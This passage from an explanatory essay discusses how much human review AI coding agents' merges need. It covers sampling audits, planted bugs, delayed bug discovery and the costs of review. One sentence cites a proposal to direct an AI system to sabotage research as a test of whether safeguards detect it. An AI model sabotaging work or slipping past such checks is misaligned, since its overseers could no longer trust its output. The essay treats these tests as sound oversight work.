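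In Willison's informal version of this rule, he would not want a company to buy a customer database unless at least two other large companies had used it successfully for six months. In the mixture of easy and hard bugs, nearly all the easy ones surface within six months, but only about 9 percent of the hard ones do. Heavy use by large companies would probably reveal more of the hard ones.

Besides waiting for bugs to surface, a team can examine randomly chosen merges much more thoroughly than usual. If 4 percent of merges are faulty and the examination never misses a bug, checking 74 merges gives a 95 percent chance of finding at least one faulty merge. That is less than half a day's output at 200 merges a day. If the examination catches only half the bugs, the team needs to check 149 merges for the same chance.

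Bodkin and colleagues use the same arithmetic for what they call comprehension audits, in which independent auditors ask the people responsible for a piece of AI research to explain it without AI help. If they can't, any release that depends on the work stops. When a quarter of a company's projects would fail, 17 random audits give a 99 percent chance of catching at least one, but when only 5 percent would fail, the same chance requires 90 audits. The audits test whether people understand the work, not whether the code is correct, but a person who understands the code is more likely to spot a silent bug, and the company gets each audit's result immediately.

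A team can plant harmless bugs to help estimate q, the share of bugs that would have surfaced by now. If 20 of 100 planted bugs surface within 90 days, q at 90 days is roughly one-fifth, although real bugs may be harder to find than planted ones. Chan and colleagues propose a related test, in which a company directs an AI system to sabotage research and checks whether its safeguards detect the sabotage.

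A company will often replace a model before all the bugs it introduced have been found. If each bug has a constant chance of surfacing and the mean delay is 2.1 years, an agent that works steadily for six months and is then retired will have had only about 11 percent of its bugs surface by then. After a full year of work, the share is 20 percent. Lopopolo's team started with GPT-5 in August 2025, and little more than a year later Bodkin and colleagues were writing about OpenAI's use of GPT-6 Astra.

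After an upgrade, a coding agent's new model may repeat some of the old model's mistakes and avoid others, so the old model's record is only partial evidence about the new one. When one of the old model's bugs surfaces, the team can give the new model the same task and see whether it makes the same mistake. Safeguards that don't depend on the model, such as a daily comparison of payments with orders, remain useful after an upgrade. A team can therefore rely more on these safeguards than on an agent's track record when deciding what the agent may do alone.

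A record from one repository may not carry over to another either. Russo found that differences between repositories explained about two-fifths of the variation in how long agents' pull requests stayed open, even after controlling for the agent and the type of change. The study measured waiting times, not bugs, but it suggests that local conditions matter a lot.

### Where each policy works better

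Addy Osmani, a software engineer, argues in *Agentic Code Review* (2026) that the right amount of review depends on how much damage a failure can do, how long the code will last and how many people need to understand it. A solo developer with no users can reasonably let AI do nearly all the reviewing if the tests are good. On a payment system, merging whatever passes the tests will cause incidents. Osmani thinks the riskiest time is when a small project gains users but its developers keep their old habits.

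A team can estimate whether a check is worth its cost. It pays if:

share of merges with a bug × share of those bugs it catches × harm per day × days each would otherwise last > cost of the check

Suppose a 15-minute review costs the mail-order firm $15 and catches half the bugs. With 4 percent of merges faulty and a mean delay of 767 days, each review prevents about 15 days of hidden bugs on average, so it pays if a typical bug does more than about $1 of harm a day. But if the reviewer catches only easy bugs, which would have surfaced within 10 days, each review prevents at most 0.2 days on average and pays only if a typical bug does more than $75 of harm a day. If a typical bug did as much harm as the missing postage charge, which lost the firm $50 a day, review would pay in the first case but not the second.

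Merging fast is the better policy when most mistakes show quickly, do little harm and are easy to undo, as in a prototype or an internal tool. Checking first is better when errors go unnoticed while harm builds up, or when nobody can reverse the damage, but only if the check can find the kind of bug that would otherwise stay hidden. For the firm's tax software, such a check could compare the program's results with a few hundred worked examples from an accountant. Another quick reading of the code by someone who shares the developer's assumptions would add little.

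Most companies have both kinds of code. Danjou suggests merging routine updates automatically if they pass their tests, and saving careful review for changes that affect behavior, shared connections between programs, or anything hard to reverse. Wang's company already has an automated reviewer that approves low-risk changes. The mail-order firm could let agents update its catalog pages without approval but require a person to approve changes to invoices. A fix for a bug that is costing money every day should be first in the review queue.
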